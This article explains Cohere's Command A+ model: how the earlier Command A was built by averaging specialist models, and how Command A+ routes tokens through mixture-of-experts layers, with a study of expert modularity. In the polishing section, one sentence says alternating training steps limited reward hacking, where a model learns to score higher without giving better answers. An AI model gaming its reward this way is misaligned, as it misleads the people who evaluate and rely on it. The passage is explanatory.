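# Command A+ and the Merging of Cohere's Command A Models

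## Command A+ and the four models it replaced

Command A+ is a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. The Canadian company Cohere released it on 20 May 2026. It replaced the general-purpose Command A and three variants that Cohere had built on that model: Command A Vision for reading images, Command A Reasoning for problems that need working out, and Command Translate. Cohere wrote in its launch post, *Introducing Command A+* (2026), that the new model outdoes all of its predecessors and "unifies their capabilities into a single scalable model".

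### Cohere and its customers

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. Two years earlier, Gomez had co-written the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Cohere sells mainly to organisations such as banks, manufacturers, energy companies, hospitals and government departments. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to merge with the German firm Aleph Alpha, but regulators still have to approve the merger. The combined company would have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and Cohere presents it as a transatlantic supplier of "sovereign AI".

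"Sovereign" here means that the customer decides where the model runs and who can see the data. Most people use a language model by sending text over the internet to its maker's servers and getting text back. A defence ministry may not be allowed to do that with its files, or a bank with its clients' accounts, and either may dislike depending on a supplier who can change the model or the price. In its press release for the launch, Cohere (2026) offered such customers a model to install in a private section of a cloud service, on their own premises, or on "air-gapped" machines with no outside connection. Frosst described the aim as letting organisations "own their intelligence layer instead of renting it". This is a sales pitch, but the constraint behind it is real, and it makes running several models a burden. A customer who runs four models has to find hardware for each and keep them all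 secure and up to date, while one who rents access can switch between them by changing a name in a request.

Cohere says Command A+ came out of its experience with North, its workplace software for building and running AI agents on a company's own documents and systems. Cohere wrote that after a year of installing North for customers, it wanted one model that was simpler to deploy and could run locally. North has since become less tied to Cohere's models, because the version announced in Cohere's *North 2* in October 2026 lets customers use models from other makers.

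### Five models in fourteen months

Cohere released Command A in March 2025 for business use in 23 languages, above all for agents and for answering questions from documents that the surrounding software fetches. Three variants followed that summer. Command A Vision, released on 31 July, was Cohere's first model to accept images, and Command A Reasoning, released on 21 August, was its first reasoning model. On 28 August, Cohere (2025) announced Command A Translate as its first machine translation model. Kocmi, Arkhangorodsky and colleagues, in *Command-A-Translate*, describe the translator as built off Command A, and Oracle's *Cohere Command A Vision*, a guide for its cloud customers, lists Command A as the base of the image model. Command A+ came out almost nine months after Command A Translate.

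Comparing the five takes a little vocabulary. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. The context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. By the usual rule of thumb for English, three words to four tokens, Command A Translate's 8,000 tokens come to about a dozen pages, and Command A's 256,000 to a very long novel. All four predecessors are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Command A+ is a mixture-of-experts model: it uses only some of its subnetworks for each token, 25 billion parameters out of 218 billion. (The press release has 24 billion; Cohere gives 25 everywhere else.)

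| | Command A | Command A Vision | Command A Reasoning | Command A Translate | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 21 August 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 20 May 2026 |
| Parameters | 111 billion | 112 billion | 111 billion | 111 billion | 218 billion (25 billion active) |
| Languages | 23 | 6 | 23 | 23 | 48 |
| Context window (tokens) | 256,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 8,000 | 128,000 |
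| Longest output (tokens) | 8,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| Image input | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reasoning | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tool use | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (inferred) | Yes |
| Licence | Other terms | Other terms | Other terms | Other terms | Apache 2.0 |

The sizes and language counts come from the launch post, and the token limits and image input come from Cohere's overview of its models. The least certain cell is tool use for Command A Translate. Cohere lists the same seven capabilities for each model and seems to put the missing ones last. Command A Vision's list ends with reasoning and tool use, and Cohere says explicitly that this model does not support tools. By the same reading, Command A Translate does support tool use, but Cohere's sample code for it only shows translation.

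The licence row covers what a customer may do with a model after downloading it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but the licence determines whether commercial use is allowed. Apache 2.0 allows it, and VentureBeat described Command A+ as the first Cohere model released fully under that licence. Cohere calls the model "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact because the company released the parameters and not the training data.

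### What separate variants meant for a customer

A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, gives an example in the model card for Command A+, the technical description that accompanies the download. The user asks what has keys but can't open locks. The model first writes, between two markers that separate the working from the reply, that this is a riddle and that the answer is a piano or a keyboard. On harder problems the working can run to thousands of tokens, which take time and computing power to generate, so developers can cap its length or switch it off.

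In an agentic task, the model takes several steps and calls outside tools such as a database or a terminal. In another example from Cohere Labs, a developer gives Command A+ a written description of a function that looks up a day's sales, and a user asks for a summary of 29 September 2023. The model replies with a structured request containing the function's name and the date. The model has no direct access to the tool, so the developer's program runs the query and adds the result (sales of 10,000, from 250 units) to the conversation. The model then writes its answer from those numbers and can mark which result supports each figure. In longer tasks, the model repeats this loop, using each result to shape its next request.

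A company might want an agent to process a scanned invoice from a Japanese supplier. The agent would have to read the scan, check the total against the quantities and tax, and look up the matching order in a database. None of the 2025 models could do this alone. Command A Vision accepted images, but Cohere officially supported it in only six languages, all European, and it could not query the database. Command A Reasoning handled Japanese and could query the database, but it could not read the scan. Command A could not read the scan either, and it did not reason step by step. Command A Translate could have translated the text into English, but only after another program had extracted it.

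The customer could chain two models together, using one to turn the scan into text and another to reason over the text and send the query. This requires running two large models for one job and writing the software that connects them. Chaining also loses information between the models. If the first model misreads a digit, or flattens a table so that prices no longer line up with items, the second has only the faulty text and cannot check the image. A single model with all the abilities can keep the image in its context window while it reasons and waits for the database to respond.

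Cohere recommends Command A+ for this sort of work, in which the model acts on a mixture of text and images. The launch post reports the model's results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring. One of them, AIME 2025, consists of 30 mathematics questions. Cohere gave the model each question ten times and reported the share of the 300 answers that were correct. Some of the other figures come from internal tests on North, scored by a language model, which outsiders cannot repeat. The launch post covers image understanding, Japanese and tool use, but largely in separate tests, and it has no score for a task like the invoice, which needs all three. Good scores on the separate abilities suggest that the model is more likely to succeed at such a task, but they don't measure how often it does.

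### Three meanings of "merged"

Cohere compares the new model with the old ones under the heading "Command, consolidated". Consolidation here means replacing several models with one set of weights (parameters) that can do all their work. People also describe the models as "merged", which could mean three different things. Cohere might have replaced four products with one, so that customers have only one model to install. It might have trained one network on all the tasks. Or it might have averaged the weights of the old models to make a new one, a technique called model merging, which it had used on specialist models when it made Command A.

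Cohere claims that Command A+ is a single network as well as a single product. In its release note, it says the model handles image input, reasoning, translation and agentic tasks "all within the same model", and in its overview it refers to "single model weights". Anyone with the hardware can check this much, because the same download accepts pictures, writes out its reasoning and produces tool calls. Cohere's overview still listed all four older models as live in December 2026, so "replaced" means that Cohere now offers Command A+ for new work, not that it has withdrawn the others.

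Cohere does not claim to have averaged the old weights, and there is good evidence that it did not. Averaging pairs each parameter in one network with its counterpart in another, so the networks must have the same shape. Command A+ has a different design from the earlier dense models, nearly twice their parameters, and a new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). These differences don't fully rule out reuse of the old weights, because a developer can start a mixture-of-experts model from copies of a dense model's layers. But the EU's AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained a general-purpose model on. Under "model dependencies", the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name any model already on the EU market that they modified, by fine-tuning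 or otherwise, to make the new one. In Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026), that entry is "n/a". Cohere could have started from an unreleased model without naming it, but the entry would be much harder to reconcile with starting from Command A, which Cohere has sold since March 2025.

The old family did contribute to Command A+ through training data. In the same summary, Cohere reports that it trained Command A+ partly on synthetic data generated by its own models, including Command A.

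Cohere has published little about how it trained one network to do all this. According to its documentation, the model first learned general patterns from a large collection of unlabelled data. The company then applied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The EU summary lists some of the data sources, including Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and outside vendors. The model card describes the architecture. Cohere has not published the share of training that went to images, reasoning or translation, or the order in which the model learned them.

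A technical report would normally contain such details, but Cohere appears not to have written one for Command A+. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard et al., September 2026), written by Cohere researchers, cites a full report for Command A but only the launch post for Command A+. The paper describes a newer translation model built on the same foundation as Command A+. The first step in training that model was to fine-tune four models and merge them, so Cohere was still using the technique. It is not known whether specialist versions of Command A+ were similarly averaged during its training.

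This gap limits what we can conclude from comparisons with the older models. Command A+ combines their abilities, but it is also larger, built differently and trained on later data. If it reads charts better than Command A Vision, nobody outside Cohere can tell how much of the gain came from combining the abilities and how much would have come from a new image model of the same size.

In the release note, Cohere called Command A+ "the last model in the Command A family". The company continued to offer single-purpose models, though. By December 2026 it had two, North Mini Code for programming and North Small Translate for translation, which share the North name with the workplace software.

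## Command A: specialist models averaged into one

Cohere published much more about how it trained Command A, the first model in the family, than about how it trained the last. Command A had to write code, answer questions from company documents, solve mathematics problems, work in 23 languages and turn down harmful requests, all with a single set of parameters. Cohere reported in its technical report, *Command A* (2025), that it trained a separate copy of the model for each field and averaged the copies' parameters, then repeated both steps starting from the averaged model. Developers usually fine-tune one model in several stages on changing mixtures of data instead. Cohere called its method the first large-scale attempt to combine parallel tracks of training in this way.

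One reason was that the fields need different training. A program can generate coding exercises in bulk and check the answers by running them, while examples of safe behaviour more often come from human annotators. A joint training run needs one data mixture and one set of settings that suit every field. With separate copies, each team could choose its own data and settings without waiting for the others.

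*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes another group that later met the same problem while building a model for corporate use. The developers first tried reinforcement learning on several fields together, but the model got worse at following instructions because it relaxed strict constraints while it improved on the other rewards. They then trained three copies separately and merged them.

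Cohere could also have kept its specialists separate and sent each question to the right one, but then it would have to keep all of them in memory. Command A needs only two GPUs (the processors that run most language models), according to Cohere's *Announcing Command A*. Six specialists of that size would need six times the memory for their parameters.

### Six specialists, made twice

Training began with a base model, which had learned from trillions of tokens of text to predict the next token but not to answer requests. Cohere then trained it into an "Instruct" model that could answer them. For much of the training data for this step, human annotators rated two machine-written answers to the same prompt and rewrote the better one if it didn't get the top rating. Cohere used the rewrites as examples for supervised fine-tuning. It used the ratings to pair better and worse answers for preference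 training, which makes a model more likely to produce the better ones.

The company then made six copies of the Instruct model and fine-tuned each on its own data:

- The code specialist learned from tasks in eight programming languages and five dialects of the database language SQL. Cohere gave priority to examples that passed tests when run.
- The safety specialist saw requests it should refuse alongside harmless ones with similar wording, so that it would not refuse everything that sounded dangerous.
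- The retrieval specialist learned to search for documents, answer from them and cite them. Its field also took in other uses of tools.
- The mathematics specialist trained mostly on synthetic problems, which worked better than human-written ones.
- The multilingual specialist covered translation, reasoning, safety and tool use across the 23 languages.
- The general long-context specialist alternated between sequences of 16,000 and 256,000 tokens, in a ratio of three to one.

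Cohere merged these six into one model, which it called a "soup". From the soup it made six new specialists for the same fields, using reinforcement learning or preference training. The training differed between fields even more than in the first round. The code specialist's reward was the fraction of tests its program passed, or -1 if it produced no code. No program can score a translation or a refusal so cleanly, and for safety and languages Cohere relied on pairs of better and worse answers. Cohere then merged the six new specialists and trained the result in a last phase, called "polishing", to produce Command A.

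Some teams also did smaller merges within their own tracks. The code team trained the same model several times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data, and averaged the best two or three. The average was a better starting point for further training than any single run. The same method slightly improved the multilingual team's results in supervised fine-tuning but not in preference training.

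### The arithmetic of a merge

In a linear merge, each parameter of the new model is a weighted average of the matching parameters in the specialists:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + \dots + w_K\theta_K, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K = 1$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for all the parameters of specialist $i$, and $K$ is the number of specialists, six in each of the two main merges. The weight $w_i$ is that specialist's share in the average. (People also call a network's parameters its "weights", but in this section the word means only these shares.)

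In an invented example, two specialist models start with the same three parameters, A, B and C, all set to 1.0. Training one on code raises A and C, and training the other on safety lowers B and C.

| | Shared start | Code specialist | Safety specialist | Merge, 0.5 code and 0.5 safety | Merge, 0.8 code and 0.2 safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter A | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
| Parameter B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
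| Parameter C | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.36 |

With equal weights, A comes to 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.30, so the merge keeps half of the code specialist's change. If the merged model does badly on code tests, the developer can raise the code specialist's weight to 0.8, which moves A to 1.48. But the weights must sum to 1, so the safety specialist's weight falls to 0.2. B moves back to 0.88, and the merge keeps only a fifth of the safety specialist's change. The two specialists pulled parameter C in opposite directions, so at equal weights their changes cancel and C returns to its original value.

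The same thing holds in general. If all the specialists start from the same model $\theta_0$, the formula can be rewritten as

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + w_1(\theta_1 - \theta_0) + \dots + w_K(\theta_K - \theta_0)$$

so the merge adds up everyone's changes, each shrunk by its weight. With six specialists at equal weights, each change shrinks to a sixth of its size. Nothing in the formula guarantees that a model still writes good code after that. Developers have to merge and test.

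Cohere chose the weights by manual search, raising the weight of specialists whose fields were lagging and trying small variations on the best candidate so far. Giving a specialist more weight usually improved its field, but the damage to other fields was much harder to predict. Results were stable at Command A's size. Large changes to the weights moved performance in a field by only 2–3%, and very few candidates failed badly at anything.

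Because merging requires no training, Cohere could rebalance the model quickly after the specialists were finished. A linear merge of linear merges is also linear, which made a pipeline with nested merges easier to follow. For example, if the code specialist is the average of three runs and has a weight of 0.3, each run contributes 0.1 to the final model.

### When specialists collide

Some specialists made others worse when Cohere combined them. The company called these cases collisions and looked for them with leave-one-out merges, which combine all the specialists but one. Scores in the remaining fields should rise somewhat in any such merge, because the other five specialists share the missing one's weight. But if mathematics scores, for example, rise much more than the others when the safety specialist is left out, the two probably conflict.

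Cohere traced some collisions to small differences in style or formatting between the specialists' versions of shared data. It kept the models compatible by mixing a little data from other fields into each specialist's training. The best mathematics models were not always the best ones to merge. The team got better results by first merging candidates with instruction-following models, then choosing among them based on the outcome. Cohere concluded that consistency between specialists matters more than the peak performance of any one of them.

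A shared starting point helped for similar reasons. Command A uses special tokens to mark things such as tool calls, and each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. A specialist trained without tool calls leaves those embeddings untrained, and including them in the average would dilute the trained ones. Cohere tried taking these embeddings only from the specialists that had trained them, but got much better results by first teaching the Instruct model every special token, even roughly, and then merging as normal. The Instruct model could also already handle long documents. Fine-tuning tends to weaken that ability, and Cohere found it hard to restore.

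Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) showed in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that averaging can produce a much worse model when the specialists have drifted far from their common starting point. They added mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 31.3 on their overall measure. Averaging four specialists raised the score to 36.9, but retraining one model on all the data reached 47.8. They repeated the merge with specialists that had first gone through mid-training, a longer stage of learning from large collections of text in their field. That merge scored 6.5, far below the original model. Their alternative method keeps the specialists' main layers side by side, as subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model, and scored 49.1.

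Command A has almost sixteen times as many parameters, and its teams adjusted the specialists to fit one another, so those losses may not apply to it. But Cohere reports no version of Command A trained on all the data at once, so we can't tell whether merging produced a better model than joint training would have, or was mainly easier to organise.

### How much ability survived

Cohere puts the average loss from merging at 1.8% of the specialists' scores. Most scores stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist's, and some rose. Merging preserved retrieval and general ability best and code worst. The 1.8% figure probably understates the loss a little, because it covers the metrics that Cohere tracked during merging, and staff used such metrics to choose the weights.

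The technical report also gives scores for the code specialist and the finished model side by side. A few of them show how uneven an average can be:

| Test | Code specialist | Command A |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (short Python programs) | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| Translating COBOL, an old business language, into Python | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Spider, development set (writing SQL queries) | 85.5 | 79.5 |
| Bird (SQL queries on messier databases) | 58.5 | 59.5 |
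| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 23.4 | 26.8 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 8.9 | 14.7 |

The finished model scored almost nine points lower than the specialist on COBOL, a language that matters to banks with decades-old software, but it was better at editing existing code. Cohere had not trained for code editing, so that gain may come from skills from other specialists. The finished model had also been polished, unlike the specialist, so the effects of polishing and merging cannot be separated using the table.

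Much of what a merge loses seems recoverable. Cohere describes merging as coarse, because averaging good models doesn't necessarily produce a good model. A small amount of further fine-tuning, with adjustments 10 to 20 times smaller than in the main fine-tuning, brought many scores back to the specialists' level or above it. Cohere's intuition is that the abilities are still present after a merge but slightly out of line with each other, though the company did not test this directly.

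Cohere also tried more complex merging methods, including SLERP, which moves from one model to another along an arc instead of a straight line, and task vectors, which treat each specialist's changes as something to add or subtract. It found no significant improvement and stayed with linear merging.

Later studies are less favourable to simple averaging. In *CoMerge* (2026), it kept about 91% of the performance of specialists in five fields. TIES, a method that discards small changes and resolves conflicts like the one over parameter C, kept about 95%. These results may differ from Cohere's because Cohere tuned the weights by hand and retrained specialists that didn't fit, whereas the *CoMerge* experiments used fixed specialists, which left more problems for a more sophisticated formula to fix.

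### The cost of testing each merge

Testing the average of six models takes far more computing than creating it, because the tests have to be run on a model with 111 billion parameters. Cohere used about 500 separate metrics to guide the final version of Command A and named evaluation as a significant bottleneck.

Researchers at Cohere and its research arm returned to this problem the following year in *SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha et al., 2026). *SimMerge* points out that most merging methods give different results depending on the order in which the models are merged, so six models and three methods to choose from at each step already allow 174,960 different plans. The researchers trained a small network to predict which plan would work, using signals that take little compute to measure, such as how similar two specialists' parameters are and how far their predictions differ on a few sample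 inputs.

The group trained the predictor on 240 merges of pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Linear merging worked best in 96 of them, SLERP in 88 and TIES in 56, so no single method was reliable for every merge. The group then applied the predictor, without retraining it, to three-way merges of specialists built on the 111-billion-parameter Command A base. The merges it selected scored on average 7.8% below the relevant specialist, compared with 14.5% below for linear merging and 12.4% below for SLERP.

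That 14.5% and the much better 1.8% for Command A measure different things, because Bolton and colleagues mixed the models half and half at every step and did not tune the weights. If anything, the gap suggests how much of Command A's result may have depended on the slow search that the predictor is meant to replace.

### Polishing

The second merged model could do the tasks of all six specialists, but people didn't much like its answers. Cohere therefore added a training phase to improve tone, style and general helpfulness, and to repair damage from merging.

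Polishing depended on a reward model, a separate network trained on human judgements to predict which answers people prefer. The merged model first wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and Cohere fine-tuned the merged model on the top-ranked answers. Cohere then used preference training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. For mathematics and code, each pair instead matched a correct solution with a wrong one, or a program that passed its tests with one that failed. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model wrote two new answers to each prompt and learned from their scores.

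Cohere alternated between the last two steps until human preference stopped improving. It found that one step tended to correct what the other had made worse. Switching between them also limited reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher without giving better answers.

To measure the effect of polishing, annotators compared answers from Command A and OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 800 prompts, without knowing which was which. A tie counted as half a win. Before polishing, the merged model won 43.2% of comparisons on general tasks, 41.4% on reasoning and 30.0% on code. After polishing, Command A won 50.4%, 51.4% and 46.8%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the final win rates mean little, but the rise of almost 17 points on code is large for one phase of training.

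Some of the gain probably came from presentation, since Cohere says the annotators particularly liked how Command A kept to a requested format or style. But the company also credits polishing with the biggest improvement in the model's ability to answer safely without refusing too much.

### Why separate variants followed

Within six months, Cohere had released three more models built on Command A, each for an ability the merge had not supplied. Cohere has not explained why it kept them separate, but the merging method suggests some reasons.

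Image input is the simplest example of an ability that merging could not add. All the specialists accepted only text, and averaging cannot create a component that none of them has. A model that reads images needs extra components to convert them into a form the language network can process, and Command A Vision is about a billion parameters larger than its base.

Command A had some basis for reasoning, with a mathematics specialist and tool-use training that included a short passage of reasoning before each call. It scored 23.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics questions against GPT-4o's 9.3%, a respectable result in early 2025 for a model that did not work through problems at length. Teaching it to do so required more training. Cohere could have added a reasoning specialist to the merge, but that specialist would have taken weight from the other six, and Cohere would have had to redo the evaluation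 and polishing. Long training also tends to move a model further from the shared start, and Morrison and colleagues found that averaging broke down when models had moved far from it. Nobody has published a test of this on Command A.

Translation was already one of the multilingual specialist's tasks, and the merged model was decent at it. In Cohere's tests on NTREX, a set of translated news texts, it scored 68.8 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 71.0 for GPT-4o. Cohere estimates that when two systems are 1.67 points apart on this measure, human judges agree with its ranking about three times out of four, so the 2.2-point gap was probably noticeable. A general model has to use the same parameters for translation and everything else, but a variant for translation alone could give up some of its other abilities to translate better.

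Command A+ brought these abilities back into one model, but Cohere has not said whether it did this by merging. Cohere's documentation for Command A+ describes training "over a wide spectrum of domains and capabilities". The Command A report uses almost the same phrase to introduce its specialist models, but the Command A+ documentation doesn't mention any specialists.

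## How Command A+ fits many abilities into one network

Cohere describes Command A+ as its first mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses a different selection of its parameters for each token. This design allows abilities to occupy separate compartments, with mathematics in one part of the network and Arabic in another, but it doesn't create those compartments. When a team of researchers looked for six, only one passed their strictest test.

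### How a token reaches its experts

Command A+ turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a series of layers that each change it a little. It then uses the final vector to predict the next token. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a reference site for model designs, lists 32 layers.

Each layer uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, so that after "the river had flooded", the vector for "bank" can take on the sense of a riverbank. The layer also processes each token's vector on its own. A dense model does this with one large subnetwork, while Command A+ has 129 smaller ones in each layer, called experts, and uses nine of them for each token.

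The steps for one token in one layer appear in Cohere's model card and in the code of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models:

1. A small component called the router multiplies the vector by a table of learned numbers. The result is 128 raw scores, one for each expert except the shared one.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the vector. The other 120 stay idle.
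3. The layer adds up the eight outputs, with more weight on the experts that scored higher.
4. The shared expert, which has no score, processes every token. The layer adds its output to the total or averages the two, depending on a setting.

The weights in step 3 come from what Cohere calls a normalized sigmoid. The sigmoid function squeezes any raw score $z$ into a number between 0 and 1, and dividing by the sum makes the eight weights add up to 1:

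$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\sigma(z_i)}{\sum_{j \in T} \sigma(z_j)}$$

Here $T$ is the set of eight chosen experts. The table shows a made-up example in which the router chooses three of a layer's six experts. The last column shows the weights those three would get from softmax, the function Cohere replaced.

| Expert | Raw score | After the sigmoid | Weight | Weight under softmax |
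|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.417 | 0.665 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.346 | 0.245 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.237 | 0.090 |
| D | -0.5 | 0.378 | not chosen | not chosen |
| E | -1.0 | 0.269 | not chosen | not chosen |
| F | -2.0 | 0.119 | not chosen | not chosen |

Expert A's weight is 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.731 + 0.500) = 0.417. Softmax would give A a weight of about two-thirds, so the sigmoid distributes weight more evenly in this example.

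The next layer's router repeats the selection using the changed vector. A single layer has about 1.4 trillion combinations of eight experts out of 128.

*Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026) points out that the subnetworks, called "experts", specialise through training and not through design. The router and the experts learn together. If one expert happens to process Arabic slightly better than the others, training tends to raise its score on Arabic tokens, so it receives more of them and improves further.

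### Keeping the load even

This feedback can send most of the tokens to a few experts and leave the others with too little training to be useful. The heavily used experts also become bottlenecks, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains. Developers often spread the experts over several GPUs, and those with less work have to wait for the busiest one.

The older remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the error that training tries to reduce. This gives training two goals that can conflict. A small penalty leaves the load uneven, and a large one makes the model worse at predicting text.

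Cohere used an "additive bias" instead. It gives no details, but the description matches a method from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. They add a number $b_i$, the bias, to each expert's score before choosing the best. After every batch of training text, they adjust it:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

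Here $c_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received in the batch, $\bar{c}$ is the average over all experts, and $u$ is a small step, 0.001 in the main experiments. The update therefore subtracts 0.001 for an expert with more tokens than average and adds 0.001 for an expert with fewer.

Suppose expert C in the table has been receiving too many tokens and D too few for long enough that their biases have reached -0.10 and +0.10, which takes at least 100 batches at this step size. With the biases added, C's score falls from 0.500 to 0.400 and D's rises from 0.378 to 0.478, so D takes C's place. But the weights still come from the original scores, so D gets 0.378 / (0.881 + 0.731 + 0.378) = 0.190. The bias changes which experts run without inflating the contribution of one that suits the token less well. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) stresses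 the same distinction when describing DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model that also uses a bias.

Wang and colleagues compared the two remedies on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the smaller model, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72% more tokens than an even share with the penalty, and 4% more with the bias. Perplexity was also slightly better with the bias, at 9.50 rather than 9.56. (A perplexity of 9 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to pick among nine equally likely ones.) The larger model gave similar results. They also found that a sigmoid worked better than softmax in their models. These results may be why Cohere adopted both the bias and the sigmoid, but Command A+ is about 70 times the size of the larger model tested, and Cohere has not published its own comparison.

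The bias seems to apply only during training, since vLLM's code for running the finished model picks experts by their scores without adding the bias.

Even with balancing, one expert can get far more tokens than usual in a batch. Some systems set a limit and let the surplus tokens skip that expert. NVIDIA's documentation for its training software lists this "token dropping" as optional. Cohere trained Command A+ without it, which the model card describes as "dropless." Every token goes through all eight of its experts, even if the other experts have to wait for the overloaded one.

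In Command A+, the router finds the best experts for each token, without any influence from later text. Cohere could have balanced the load perfectly by giving each expert the same number of tokens, chosen to suit that expert. But then which experts process a token would depend on the tokens after it, which the model has to learn to predict. Wang and colleagues calculated that in a model with nine layers and 16 experts, this could leak 50 bits of information per token, enough to identify the next one.

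### Attention carried over from Command A

Cohere kept Command A's attention pattern of three sliding-window layers for every global layer, which gives Command A+ 24 sliding-window layers and eight global ones. A global layer can use information from anywhere earlier in the context window, while a sliding-window layer reaches back only a fixed number of tokens. Applying a definition on the first page of a contract to a clause on the last requires the global layers, but matching a verb to its subject usually requires only the last few words.

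Mixing sliding-window and global layers saves memory. For each token it has read, the model stores some numbers in every layer to use when processing later tokens. Raschka puts this at 128 kibibytes per token across all the layers. If every layer kept everything, a full context window of 128,000 tokens would take up about 17 gigabytes. But a sliding-window layer can discard the numbers for tokens outside its window, so only the storage for the eight global layers keeps growing, and it takes up about 4 gigabytes at full context.

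The two kinds of layer also treat word order differently. The sliding-window layers use rotary positional embeddings, which rotate each token's vector by an angle that depends on its position, so comparisons between tokens reflect the distance between them. The global layers have no positional embeddings and match tokens mainly by content, regardless of distance.

Command A+ also inherited Command A's parallel layout. In a standard transformer layer, attention runs first and a dense subnetwork then processes its output. In Command A, both start from the same input and the layer adds their outputs. Cohere found while developing Command A that this gave the same quality with much higher throughput. Command A+ keeps the layout but replaces the dense subnetwork with the experts.

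### Less arithmetic per token

For each token, a model does roughly two operations per parameter it uses, a multiplication and an addition. Command A+ uses 25 billion parameters, so it needs about 50 billion operations per token. Command A and the three variants built on it each use 111 billion, so each needs about 222 billion operations, or 4.4 times as many. These estimates leave out some of the work of attention, which grows with the length of the text. The gain in speed is smaller than the saving in arithmetic, since arithmetic is only part of what takes time. Cohere measured up to 63% more tokens per second from Command A+ than from Command A Reasoning at the same precision.

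All 218 billion parameters still have to be held in memory, because two neighbouring tokens may use entirely different experts.

The two totals also give a rough idea of how much of the network every token shares. Let $e$ be the size in billions of parameters of one scored expert from each layer, taken together, and let $c$ be the size of everything that runs for every token: the attention, the shared expert and the smaller parts. If the scored experts are all the same size, then

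$$128e + c = 218, \qquad 8e + c = 25$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $120e = 193$, so $e$ is about 1.6 and $c$ about 12. Nearly half of the 25 billion parameters that process an Arabic word therefore also process a line of Python, and any compartments would have to be in the other half.

### A search for separate compartments

A mixture-of-experts model can be built by combining older models. In *Nexus*, Gritsch, Zhang and colleagues (2024), mostly from Cohere, studied how to turn dense specialist models into the experts of a single network. Morrison and colleagues' alternative to averaging also keeps the specialists' layers side by side. There is no evidence that Cohere built Command A+ this way, but a network can also develop compartments during ordinary training.

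In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) of Transformer Lab tested Command A+ for groups of experts specialised by field. The model's public weights made this possible, and the main study took less than 30 hours on one GPU. They fed the model labelled texts and recorded which experts the router chose. For each of six fields (mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they selected the 16 experts with the highest "lift", a measure of how much more often the router chose an expert for that field than it usually did. They excluded the shared expert. They preregistered the groups, recording them before any further tests so that they could not adjust them to suit the results.

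Routing alone can't show what an expert contributes, because the model might do just as well without it. The team switched off one group of experts at a time by setting their router scores to minus infinity. The router then chose the eight highest-scoring experts from the remaining 112, so the model still used the same amount of computation. The team confirmed that no tokens reached the disabled experts.

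If a group is a true compartment, switching it off should seriously damage its own field and do little harm elsewhere. The researchers set two conditions. First, the damage to the group's own field had to exceed that from switching off 16 random experts, with the threshold set at the average for about ten such random groups plus two standard deviations. Second, the damage to any other field could be at most a third of the damage to the group's own. A stricter version of the test applied both conditions to the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals, to allow for chance in the choice of test items.

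They measured most of the damage as a rise in loss, the model's average error in predicting each token. The unit is the nat, and each extra nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. These are the main results:

| Group switched off | Rise in loss in its own field | Limit set by random groups | Worst rise in another field | Original test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Passed | Passed |
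| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Passed by 0.002 | Failed |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Failed | Failed |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Passed | Failed |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Failed by 0.009 | Failed |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | Not given | Failed | Failed |

The table covers side effects among languages and among abilities, but not between the two. It doesn't show, for example, whether the model became worse at code without its Arabic experts.

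### Why only Arabic passed

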